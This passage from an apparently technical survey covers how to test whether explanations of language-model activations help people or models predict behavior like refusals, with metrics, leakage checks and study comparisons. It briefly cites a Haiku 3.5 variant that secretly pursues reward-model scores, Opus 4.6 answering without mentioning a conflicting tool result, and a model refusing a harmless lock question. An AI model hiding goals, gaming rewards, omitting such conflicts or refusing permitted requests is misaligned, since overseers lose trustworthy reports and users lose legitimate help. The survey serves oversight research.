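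Some explanations imply nothing about the case being tested. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) leaves those cases out and calculates precision, the share of correct predictions among the rest. People disagree about which cases to leave out. When an explanation compared the lifespans of two animals, some annotators thought it settled how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others objected that it mentioned neither turtles nor sharks. The researchers therefore told annotators to judge whether the explanation logically entails an answer.

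Precision can make a verbalizer look good even if its explanations rarely imply an answer. Suppose they imply one for 50 of 200 requests, and the simulator gets 45 of those right, for a precision of 90%. If the simulator is right 70% of the time when it has to guess, it gets 105 of the other 150 right. Its total is then 150 of 200, or 75%, which is only 5 points better than guessing on every request. Precision is worth reporting, but together with the number of requests it leaves out.

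### When misbehavior is rare

Accuracy is a good measure for predicting refusals if the model refuses about half of the requests, but it fails for rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 cases, a simulator that always predicts good behavior is right 99% of the time. Suppose a second simulator reads the explanations and flags 58 cases, including 8 of the 10 where the model misbehaves. An overseer would prefer the second simulator, but with 50 false alarms and 2 misses, its accuracy is only 94.8%.

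| Simulator | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Ranking score (AUC) | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts misbehavior | 99.0% | 50.0% | 0.50 | −0.056 |
| Flags 58 cases, 8 correctly | 94.8% | 87.5% | 0.87 | −0.038 |

Balanced accuracy averages how often the simulator is right when the model misbehaves and how often it is right when the model doesn't. For the second simulator, these rates are 8 of 10 and 940 of 990. A simulator that always makes the same prediction gets 50%, however rare the behavior is. But balanced accuracy hides the false alarms. Here 50 of the 58 flags are false, and someone would have to look into all 58.

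A ranking score requires the simulator to estimate how likely misbehavior is in each case. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case of misbehavior gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting one half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the researcher doesn't have to choose an alarm threshold. Denamganaï uses a score of this kind to compare a true account of a conversation with false ones, but only within each conversation. This shows whether the evidence is informative, but in effect it allows a different alarm threshold for every conversation. An overseer who will use one threshold for all conversations should rank all the cases together.

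Log scores also check whether the stated probabilities are reasonable. The score is the logarithm of the probability the simulator gave to what happened, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and any other prediction scores below 0. Pres and colleagues use this score for models that have learned to imitate biased coins. The model states a coin's chance of heads, and the score is the log probability of the model's own flips given that stated chance. In the table, the first simulator gives every case a 1% chance of misbehavior, and the second gives 14% to the cases it flags and 0.2% to the rest. If the second simulator gave the flagged cases 90% instead, its AUC would stay the same, but its log score would fall to −0.130, far worse than that of the first simulator, which never flags anything. If an outcome given a 0% chance happens even once, the average score becomes minus infinity, so researchers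 need to set a minimum probability.

None of these scores makes up for having too few cases of misbehavior. The rate of 8 out of 10 has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and adding ten thousand harmless cases would not reduce it. A researcher has to find or provoke more misbehavior, then reweight the cases to their natural frequency when estimating how many false alarms an overseer would face.

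### Simulation gain

To remove what the simulator could have guessed from the request alone, Hase and colleagues subtract a baseline, case by case. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the simulator predicts case $i$ correctly with the explanation and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s_i^0$ be the same for its prediction without the explanation. Over $N$ cases, the simulation gain is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i - s_i^0\right)$$

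A test might use 200 requests that a model either refuses or answers. If the simulator predicts 140 of the outcomes correctly without explanations (70%) and 156 with them (78%), the gain is 8 percentage points.

Whether 16 cases could be luck depends on a number that the two percentages leave out. Let $u$ be the number of predictions that the explanations changed from wrong to right, and $v$ the number that they changed from right to wrong. The standard error of the gain is

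$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(u+v) - \frac{(u-v)^2}{N}}$$

If the explanations fixed 26 predictions and spoiled 10, the standard error is 2.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. If they fixed 46 and spoiled 30, the gain is still 8 points, but the standard error is 4.3 and the interval runs from just below zero to about 16, so the explanations might be useless. Narrowing the interval to 4 points on either side would take about 420 cases in the first situation and about 900 in the second. A report of a simulation gain should therefore include $u$ and $v$.

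Reading a model's reasoning can lead a simulator to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. In Hong and Roth's tests, the simulator correctly predicted that a model would name El Temür as the suspected killer of Tugh Temür. After the simulator read the model's reasoning about an earlier question, which mentioned that El Temür had supposedly poisoned somebody else, it wrongly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

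The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. In Denamganaï's test of whether hints changed a model's answers, the 388 cases for one model come from only 77 questions, and Denamganaï acknowledges that this makes the intervals somewhat too narrow. Resampling whole questions or conversations corrects for this, as Denamganaï does in another experiment. For rare behavior, the same subtraction works with balanced accuracy, AUC or the log score in place of accuracy.

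An explanation can improve predictions of a model's behavior without containing information about that model. Hong and Roth found that a model's step-by-step reasoning raised a simulator's exact-match accuracy by 18 to 24 points for the three models they studied, whereas a short justification written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.5. They then gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other models' answers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage. The same control would suit verbalizers. If an explanation of one model's activation is equally useful for predicting a different model's refusals, it probably just describes the request.

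### Reading a failure

The gain could be zero for several reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three for a test on which their NLA improved only from 83% to 86% during training: the activation may not contain the information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words. A fourth is that the explanation was fine but the simulator couldn't use it.

The fourth is the easiest to check. Denamganaï planted a known signal in the evidence and confirmed that the judge models detected it. In a refusal test, a researcher could replace some explanations with a plain statement of what the model will do. If the simulator still predicts those cases badly, the problem is its instructions or its abilities.

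The activation a researcher chooses may well lack the information that drives the behavior, because the model's later layers can also draw on activations at earlier tokens. The reason for a refusal might be at the word "neighbor" and never pass through the chosen activation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. A separate analysis of the model's computation showed that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that result more than on the tool's output. Someone who explained only the activation at the tool's output could easily have predicted the wrong number. Whether an explanation includes the relevant information can also depend on the layer. NLAs for the version of Haiku 3.5 that secretly pursues high scores from reward models mentioned reward models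 when trained just before the middle layer, but not when trained two-thirds of the way through.

When explanations don't improve predictions, a probe helps show whether the activation lacks the relevant information or the text leaves it out. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the activation as input. The usual kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability of, say, refusal. The researcher trains it on cases where the behavior is known and tests it on others. If the probe predicts well but the explanations don't improve predictions, the activation contained the information and the text probably left it out.

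Denamganaï's hint experiment turned out this way. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, with and without a hint such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed the answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. At the point where the model was about to write its letter, a probe could tell these cases apart with an AUC of 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on another. For Gemma-3-12B the figures were 0.87 and 0.76. But none of the NLA explanations at that point mentioned a hint, and readers of the explanations closed at most 8% of the distance between their baseline and a perfect score. (Denamganaï had picked the token position from nine candidates because the probe did best there on Qwen, so Qwen's figures may be slightly flattering. Gemma's don't have this problem.)

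A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out, or the probe may have had too few examples, so it is worth trying other layers and tokens before concluding that the activation lacks it. The probe also has an advantage over the simulator because it trains on labeled examples of the behavior it has to predict. For example, it may learn that requests about locks tend to end in refusal, even though the simulator could have seen the topic in the request itself. For a fair comparison, the researcher should keep different versions of the same question on the same side of the split between training and test cases, and check how well a classifier does from the request alone. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the activation contains information that predicts the behavior, and the model may not be using that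 information.

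## Choosing people or language models as predictors

A good simulator resembles whoever will read the explanations. If an auditor will read them before a model's release, the test should show that people predict better with them. If a language model will read them while monitoring thousands of conversations, another language model is the natural simulator, and it matters less whether the explanations would help people. Researchers often use language models even when people will read the explanations, because people are slow and expensive.

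Most of the evidence on whether language models can replace people in these tests comes from studies of feature attributions and rationales, two older kinds of explanation. Feature attributions mark the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. Rationales are written reasons for an output, usually given by the model itself.

### A test with people

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two small classifiers. One labeled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

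The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the correct label and the classifier's output but no explanation.
2. They predicted the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Participants saw the new inputs without explanations, because some explanations would have given the answer away. They therefore had to learn something general about the classifier from 16 cases, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The counterfactual test had no learning phase. Participants saw an input, its correct label, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, then predicted the output for the edited version. They did this once without explanations and once with an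 explanation of the original output.

Both classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, so participants could have scored well by giving the correct label and ignoring the classifier. To prevent this, the researchers chose inputs that the classifier got wrong half the time and edits that changed its output half the time. Participants also had to answer every item, so a method couldn't score well by explaining only a few cases.

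The study compared five methods. LIME approximates the classifier around one input with a weighted sum of a few features. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output rarely changes. The prototype method shows a typical case similar to the input, and the decision boundary method shows edits that would flip the output. The composite combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

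| Method | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Without explanations, participants were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. The 95% intervals for the changes in accuracy range from about ±8 to ±13 points, and only two exclude zero: LIME on census records (11.3 ± 8.8) and the prototype method in the counterfactual test (9.5 ± 8.6). Even these two results are modest evidence, because with twenty overlapping comparisons about one such result would be likely by chance. Also, no group did both rounds without explanations. In the forward test everyone studied the same 16 examples twice, and a second look may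 help by itself.

One of the failures could easily happen with activation explanations too. The classifier had labeled a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The edited review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for predicting that the output would change to negative.

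### Asking people what they think of an explanation

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predict usefulness, although ratings would be much cheaper to collect than predictions. Their participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings on both datasets, although the composite had no clear effect on accuracy. On reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A larger study might find a small relationship.

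*Do Models Explain Themselves?* found much the same for rationales. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that required several facts, and explained their answers. Language models then wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and three crowdworkers judged what answer the explanation implied for each question. For example, GPT-4 said a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

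Precision, the share of correct predictions where an explanation implied an answer, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. The study had no round without explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations improved predictions. People also rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent, but these ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.02 with precision. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't account for the near-zero correlation with precision. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of might therefore not make its behavior any easier to predict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable, from utility,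 which is whether it helps someone achieve a goal.

The same study measures how widely an explanation applies. If an explanation implies answers to $n$ follow-up questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $\alpha$ is a measure of the similarity between two questions, then

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\alpha(x_i, x_j)$$

An explanation that humans don't eat meat would score higher on generality than one that Muslims don't eat pork, because it determines the answers to a more varied set of questions. Generality had almost no correlation with precision, so a test needs to report both. In the padlock case, "the model refuses requests about padlocks" might be precise, but it applies only to those requests. "The model refuses when the owner may not have agreed" also applies to requests about borrowed cars and other people's email.

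### Simulators that learn from examples

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) replaced the participants in the forward test with small neural networks. A student network trains to imitate a teacher, here a classifier of movie reviews that is right 93.5% of the time. One student trains on reviews and the teacher's outputs. Another also gets an explanation of each output, which is the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest. Both students then predict the teacher's outputs for new reviews without being given explanations.

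In one approach, the researchers pushed the student's attention toward the marked words. In the other, they trained the student to mark the words itself as a second task. The following results are for the first approach, with 1,000 training reviews and a student built on the language model BERT. When trained without explanations, the student matched the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. This rose to 93.9% with explanations based on the teacher's attention, but was 91.3% with LIME's explanations and 90.6% with randomly chosen words.

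They also tried a cheat that marked the first tenth of the words if the output was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. Anyone could tell the answer from these marks, but the student didn't see them at test time, and its accuracy fell to 82.8%.

Student networks can learn from thousands of examples, which makes small differences between methods detectable. But the ranking of methods depends partly on the student. Across all combinations of student and training approach, the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

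*ConSim* (2025), by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, uses a prompted language model as the predictor, which needs no training. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), by Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, describes the protocol and replicates it with some changes. The prompt describes a classification task and gives examples with the classifier's outputs, along with explanations in terms of concepts. Some explanations describe what the classifier associates with a class in general, and others concern a single example. The language model then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without explanations, half of which the classifier gets wrong. For comparison, the same model also makes predictions from prompts that contain no explanations. In another version, neutral labels such as "Class_1" replace the class names so that the language model can't simply solve the task itself, although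 explanations can still reveal the names.

In the replication, explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the four simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4) and worsened those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The first three agreed with one another on about 85% of predictions, but that may be largely because all three were solving the classification task themselves. High agreement between simulators therefore doesn't show that they are using the explanations.

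### Attributions and rationales compared

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth turned attributions into sentences so that one simulator, GPT-5-mini, could read both kinds of explanation. The test used three subject models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives the range of gains across the three models, in percentage points of exact-match accuracy.

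| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite of the attribution by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent wording didn't help, since the plain quotation did far better than the rewrite. For the Llama model, the most influential sentence gave a gain of 16.9 points and a randomly chosen one gave 4.5, so the attribution method was finding useful sentences.

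However, the simulator may not have seen the passage when these gains were measured. In the paper's formal description, the simulator reads the passage, but the printed prompts contain only the two questions, the model's first answer and the explanation. If the simulator didn't see the passage, a quoted sentence gave it facts about the text as well as information about the model. One of the paper's examples is consistent with this. Without an explanation, the simulator predicted that the model would date the founding of an "Office of Eastern Medicine" to 1890. According to the model's reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Anyone who runs such a test should check whether the final prompts include the passage.

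The choice of simulator also changed the results. When DeepSeek-R1 read the Llama explanations, step-by-step reasoning still produced the largest gain, at 17.9 points, but the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9. The two simulators made the same prediction in 53% of cases when given the reasoning, 29% when given the sentence, and 14% when given the rewrite. Hong and Roth also trained students, following Pruthi and colleagues. The students' ranking of the results for step-by-step reasoning was similar to GPT-5-mini's, but for attributions the two rankings were weakly related or opposite.

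### Stronger simulators gain less

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of rationales in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made yes-or-no judgments about records from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained each judgment. Five other models, or in some cases the same ones, then predicted the judgment on a similar record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The test used 7,000 pairs of real records, which avoided the medically impossible patients that automatic edits can produce.

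Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points averaged over the simulators. Because a simulator that is already accurate has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the error rate without explanations:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

This was between 11% and 37%. The next table shows each simulator's results across the subject models, with the last column calculated from the other figures.

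| Simulator | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Gain (points) | Normalized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 11.9 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 11.3 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 5.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 4.8 | 23 |

The two stronger simulators gained less than half as many points as the others, and they gained less even after normalization. This is partly because the explanations corrected a tendency to predict changes that didn't occur. When the subject model gave the same answer to both records, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% with one, compared with 17% and 12% for Gemini 3 Flash. A simulator that already expects similar cases to get the same answer makes fewer of these errors, so a gain measured with a weak simulator may depend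 a lot on that simulator's initial errors.

The choice matters less for ranking explanations. The five simulators ordered the 18 subject models fairly similarly, with a concordance of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averages over any four of the five gave almost the same order (0.95).

Using several simulators also helps to find misleading explanations. A wrong prediction by one simulator could be its own mistake, but the same error from all of them suggests that the explanation is at fault. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the subject model, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers the car should not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose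 to swerve.

Most of the gain did not depend on the subject model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced its explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer. Normalized gains fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. This fits what Hong and Roth found when they swapped step-by-step reasoning between models.

### When people and models take the same test

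An earlier paper by Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gives the most direct comparison. People and language models predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The 28 people were student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Among the language models, GPT-4.1 gained about 15 percentage points and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo about 30, on average across all the explanations tested.

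That comparison exaggerates the difference, because people had to answer every question while the models could decline, and declining counted as an error. On one set of follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44% of the questions without GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and 77% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 36% to 66%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 81% to 85%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 64% to 77%, less than half the reported gain. A large difference would still remain, because people's accuracy on the same type of question fell by 2 points.

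The gain for people, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, may be due to chance. If explanations changed more than about 60 predictions in total, the 95% interval for the gain would include zero. But participants' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, and an overseer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate is worse off than one with no explanation. One participant noted that an explanation compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that has no bearing on the model's next answer and can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

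People predicted well without explanations when a follow-up question was close to the original. They were right 76% to 82% of the time on three such types of question, often because they assumed that the model would answer the same way again. They therefore had less to gain from explanations than the weaker simulators in Mayne and colleagues' test, which made this assumption too rarely.

Pruthi and colleagues also tried their test on people. Thirty crowdworkers, in three groups, read 40 movie reviews with explanations and then predicted the classifier's output on 20 others without explanations. The group given attention-based explanations was right 69% of the time, the LIME group 68%, and the group given random words 75%. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that random words are better. But attention-based explanations did not have the clear advantage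 with people that they had with student networks.

Results also differ on how closely models' individual predictions match people's. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes-or-no questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between one person and another. On a harder task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the corresponding figures were 0.30 and 0.27. GPT-3.5 agreed with people less on both tasks, at 0.34 and 0.06. In Hong and Roth's study, by contrast, the language model matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, where coin flips would give roughly 50%.

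The instructions may explain much of this. The crowdworkers had to decide whether an explanation logically implied an answer, and had passed an exam on doing so. Hong and Roth's participants had to guess what the model would answer, which leaves more room for hunches. A language model may therefore substitute well for a trained person applying a fixed rule, but poorly for an overseer trying to guess what will happen.

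### What applies to activation explanations

The design of these tests, including the balanced cases and required answers, can be used for activation explanations almost unchanged. The warning about ratings probably applies too, because verbalizers write fluently even when they are wrong.

The size of the gains does not carry over to activation explanations. A model's step-by-step reasoning comes before its answer and can shape it, while an activation explanation comes from a separate model and doesn't affect what the subject model does. An attribution marks words that are in the input, so it can't mislead a reader about what the input says, but most of the NLA claims that Lek and colleagues checked were unsupported or wrong. A reader has to know which claims to ignore, and people and language models may differ in this skill, which the studies of rationales and attributions did not measure.

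Prior knowledge could also differ more than it does for movie reviews. A language model may guess that another model will refuse a request because it would refuse that request too. This raises its accuracy without explanations, so explanations have less room to improve it. A simulator from the subject model's own family may have a further advantage. Mayne and colleagues noticed that Gemma-3-27B seemed to do relatively well with explanations from Gemma models, although OpenAI's simulators did not do relatively well with explanations from OpenAI's models. Simulators from other families are a safer choice.

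People are expensive mainly because precise estimates need so many predictions. Hase and Bansal paid $15 an hour for about 2,200 responses and still had intervals of 8 points or more on either side. Halving those intervals would take roughly four times as many responses. Mayne and colleagues collected about 122,000 predictions from each of their three open simulators. Models are the only practical choice for comparing twenty versions of a verbalizer, and they are fairly suitable because they broadly agree on rankings.

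If people will rely on the explanations, the best few versions should then go through a smaller human test, in which people predict the same cases as the models and, like them, must answer every one. Thirty people predicting 30 cases each would give 900 predictions, enough to estimate a gain to within about 4 points if explanations change many predictions. The true interval would be somewhat wider because each person answers repeatedly. A second group should do both rounds without explanations, to measure how much practice helps. Participants will also need to study example explanations paired with what the model did next, because few people have read an NLA explanation before and its last paragraph is mostly about a single token.

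## Preventing leaked answers and shortcuts

A simulator can predict a model's behavior correctly without learning anything about the reasons for it. One cause is label leakage, where the explanation reveals the output the simulator has to predict, for example by saying "the model will refuse." Another is a shortcut, where the simulator works out the output without using the explanation, for example by predicting what it would do itself. Leakage makes explanations look more useful than they are, and shortcuts can make good and bad explanations look alike.

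### Separating the cases that leak

To detect leakage, Hase and colleagues give the simulator the explanation without the input. If it still predicts the output correctly, they count the case as leaking. For each case, the simulator predicts the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. They used T5, a small language model, as the simulator and hid either the input or the explanation in some of its training examples. Without these examples, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and did poorly when it had only the input, which would make almost any explanation look helpful.

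Their leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) builds on the simulation gain, the average of $s_i - s_i^0$ over all cases. With $n_1$ leaking cases and $n_0$ others, the gains in the two groups are

$$G_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{leaking}}(s_i - s_i^0), \qquad G_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{others}}(s_i - s_i^0)$$

The ordinary gain weights each group by its size, while the adjusted score weights them equally:

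$$G = \frac{n_1G_1 + n_0G_0}{n_1+n_0}, \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{G_1 + G_0}{2}$$

Suppose a test has 100 requests, and the explanations for 60 of them leak the answer. On those 60, the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 95%, or from 42 correct predictions to 57. On the other 40, accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, or from 24 correct predictions to 22. The total rises from 66 to 79, a raw gain of 13 points. The group gains are 25 and −5 points, so the adjusted score, which is their average, is 10. The −5 is more informative than either total because it shows that the explanations that didn't leak the answer made predictions slightly worse. A report should give both group gains along with the adjusted score.

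Adjusting for leaked answers can reverse the ranking of two sets of explanations. Hase and colleagues tested explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The simulator was right 90.1% of the time with explanations that people had written for their own answers, and the adjusted score was 14.7 points. With explanations from a model that first chose an answer and then justified it, the simulator was right 92.3% of the time, but the adjusted score was −1.3 points.

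A good explanation can leak the answer, because a good reason often implies it. Most readers of "concern about helping with a break-in" would guess that the model is about to refuse. Explanations written by people also leaked, by the same measure, about 85% of the time on these questions and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But people seem to be more impressed by leakage than they should be. When crowdworkers rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could tell the answer from the explanation alone.

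### Why the adjustment isn't enough

Classing each case as leaking or not leaking is crude. In a balanced test with two possible outputs, a simulator that learns nothing from the explanations will guess about half the outputs correctly, so about half the cases will count as leaking. The classification also groups "the model will refuse" with "concern about helping with a break-in", although only the second gives a reason. The simulator can also miss leaks. When three of the researchers did the simulator's task on 600 cases, they could tell the answer from the explanation in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had classed as not leaking.

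Hase and colleagues checked whether the two-way split affected their results by grouping cases by the probability the simulator assigned to the right output when given only the explanation. With anything from 2 to 100 groups, the scores typically changed by less than 1 point. This suggests the cutoff mattered little on their two datasets, but a finer scale still can't distinguish a reason from a bare answer if both make the output equally easy to predict.

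The averaging is a bigger problem. Pruthi and colleagues find it unclear how averaging over the two groups removes the effect of trivial explanations, and they point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks. If all but one leak, the score can be high. Suppose a verbalizer states only the outcome for 100 of 101 requests. The simulator predicts 70 of those 100 correctly without the explanations and all 100 with them, a gain of 30 points. If its prediction for the last request doesn't change, the adjusted score is 15, which is higher than in the example above, even though none of the 100 explanations gives a reason. The last request also counts as much as the other 100 together. If its explanation corrected a wrong prediction, the score would be 65, and if it made a correct prediction wrong, the score would be −35. *RORA* (2024), which proposes another way to score written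 rationales, also warns that frequent leakage can overwhelm the averaging.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) report this kind of failure in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. Their subject model judged whether a sentence was true of a picture, contradicted it, or did neither. A second model normally wrote explanations from the picture, the sentence and the judgment. They also had it write explanations from the judgment alone, so these explanations couldn't reliably describe the picture or sentence. Their adjusted score was 0.068, compared with 0.047 for the normal explanations. The difference is small, but explanations written from the judgment alone should have scored far lower.

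### Simulators that do the task themselves

Poché and colleagues examined the other problem, shortcuts, in their replication of ConSim on six datasets. The classifier was wrong about roughly half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score about 0.5.

One prompt gave the simulator only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, yet the simulator scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was right on half the texts, so even if the simulator matched it on all of those, it must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The simulator had no information about this particular classifier, so presumably both gave the same wrong answers on ambiguous texts.

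Poché and colleagues propose that simulators mostly predict from what they already know about the task, and that explanations change these predictions only a little. Several results fit this hypothesis:

- Simulators made mostly the same predictions whether or not the prompt included examples and explanations. On a dataset of movie reviews, they gave the correct label almost every time, whatever else was in the prompt.
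- In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the dentist class with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.
- Explanations helped most where the task was hard, as with comments that might express anger, annoyance or neither.
- Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

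The researchers acknowledge that these results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little useful information. The simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did no reasoning before they answered.

ConSim replaces the class names with neutral labels to prevent this shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested this defense with a baseline that only names the predicted class for each output. In the biography test, for example, the baseline links "Class_0" to "surgeon". It contains nothing about how the classifier recognizes surgeons, but it beat every real explanation method in every version of the test with anonymous labels. Hiding the class names had removed one shortcut but rewarded explanations for leaking the names. Deleting class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because a synonym or description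 can also identify the class.

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors, since these are specific to the classifier, and choosing tasks that are new or hard enough that the simulator can't simply solve them. They also suggest that every ranking include a baseline that only leaks the label, to show whether leakage improves scores. They advise using several simulators, preferably strong ones, and reporting the results for each. The tests should use enough random selections of examples to estimate effect sizes and statistical significance.

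For refusals, the counterpart of a classifier's error is a request that the subject model handles differently from most models, such as a harmless question about locks that it refuses. A researcher should include many of these requests, but shouldn't select the ones that the simulator got wrong without explanations. The simulator's accuracy on those would start at zero, so even explanations that changed its predictions at random would appear to help. The researcher can use a different simulator to select the requests.

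### When the activation already contains the answer

An explanation such as "about to answer B" can be legitimate. The verbalizer receives only the activation, so if it predicts the model's answer much more often than guessing from the topic would allow, it probably got the answer from the activation. But researchers may be able to get the same answer without a verbalizer.

The simplest alternative is the logit lens, which needs no training. At the end of its computation, a language model normalizes its last activation $h$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same steps to an activation from an earlier layer, as if it were the last one, and lists the $k$ tokens with the highest scores:

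$$\text{LL}_k(h) = \text{top}_k\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

If "B" is at the top of that list, the explanation "about to answer B" gives an overseer very little extra information. Before a refusal, the list might contain "Sorry" or "unfortunately". A prediction test should therefore include a round in which the simulator gets these tokens instead of the explanation, as Denamganaï does with the 30 most likely distinct tokens. If the simulator predicts no better from the explanations than from the list, the verbalizer isn't adding anything useful for that prediction. A probe is a stricter comparison, because the answer may be easy to find by other means even when the simulator does badly with the list. An earlier layer can represent the answer in a form that the final steps don't pick up.

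Testers have several ways to make a leaked answer less valuable.

Researchers can reduce leakage by taking the activation from an earlier token. At the word "shed" in the padlock request, the next token is still part of the request, so the logit lens will mostly list ways to continue the sentence. An explanation that mentions a coming refusal would then give the overseer new information. A researcher could run the lens at every position and use the latest position where its tokens don't improve the simulator's predictions. But the model may not yet have computed whether it will refuse at that point, in which case the explanation can't reveal a refusal.

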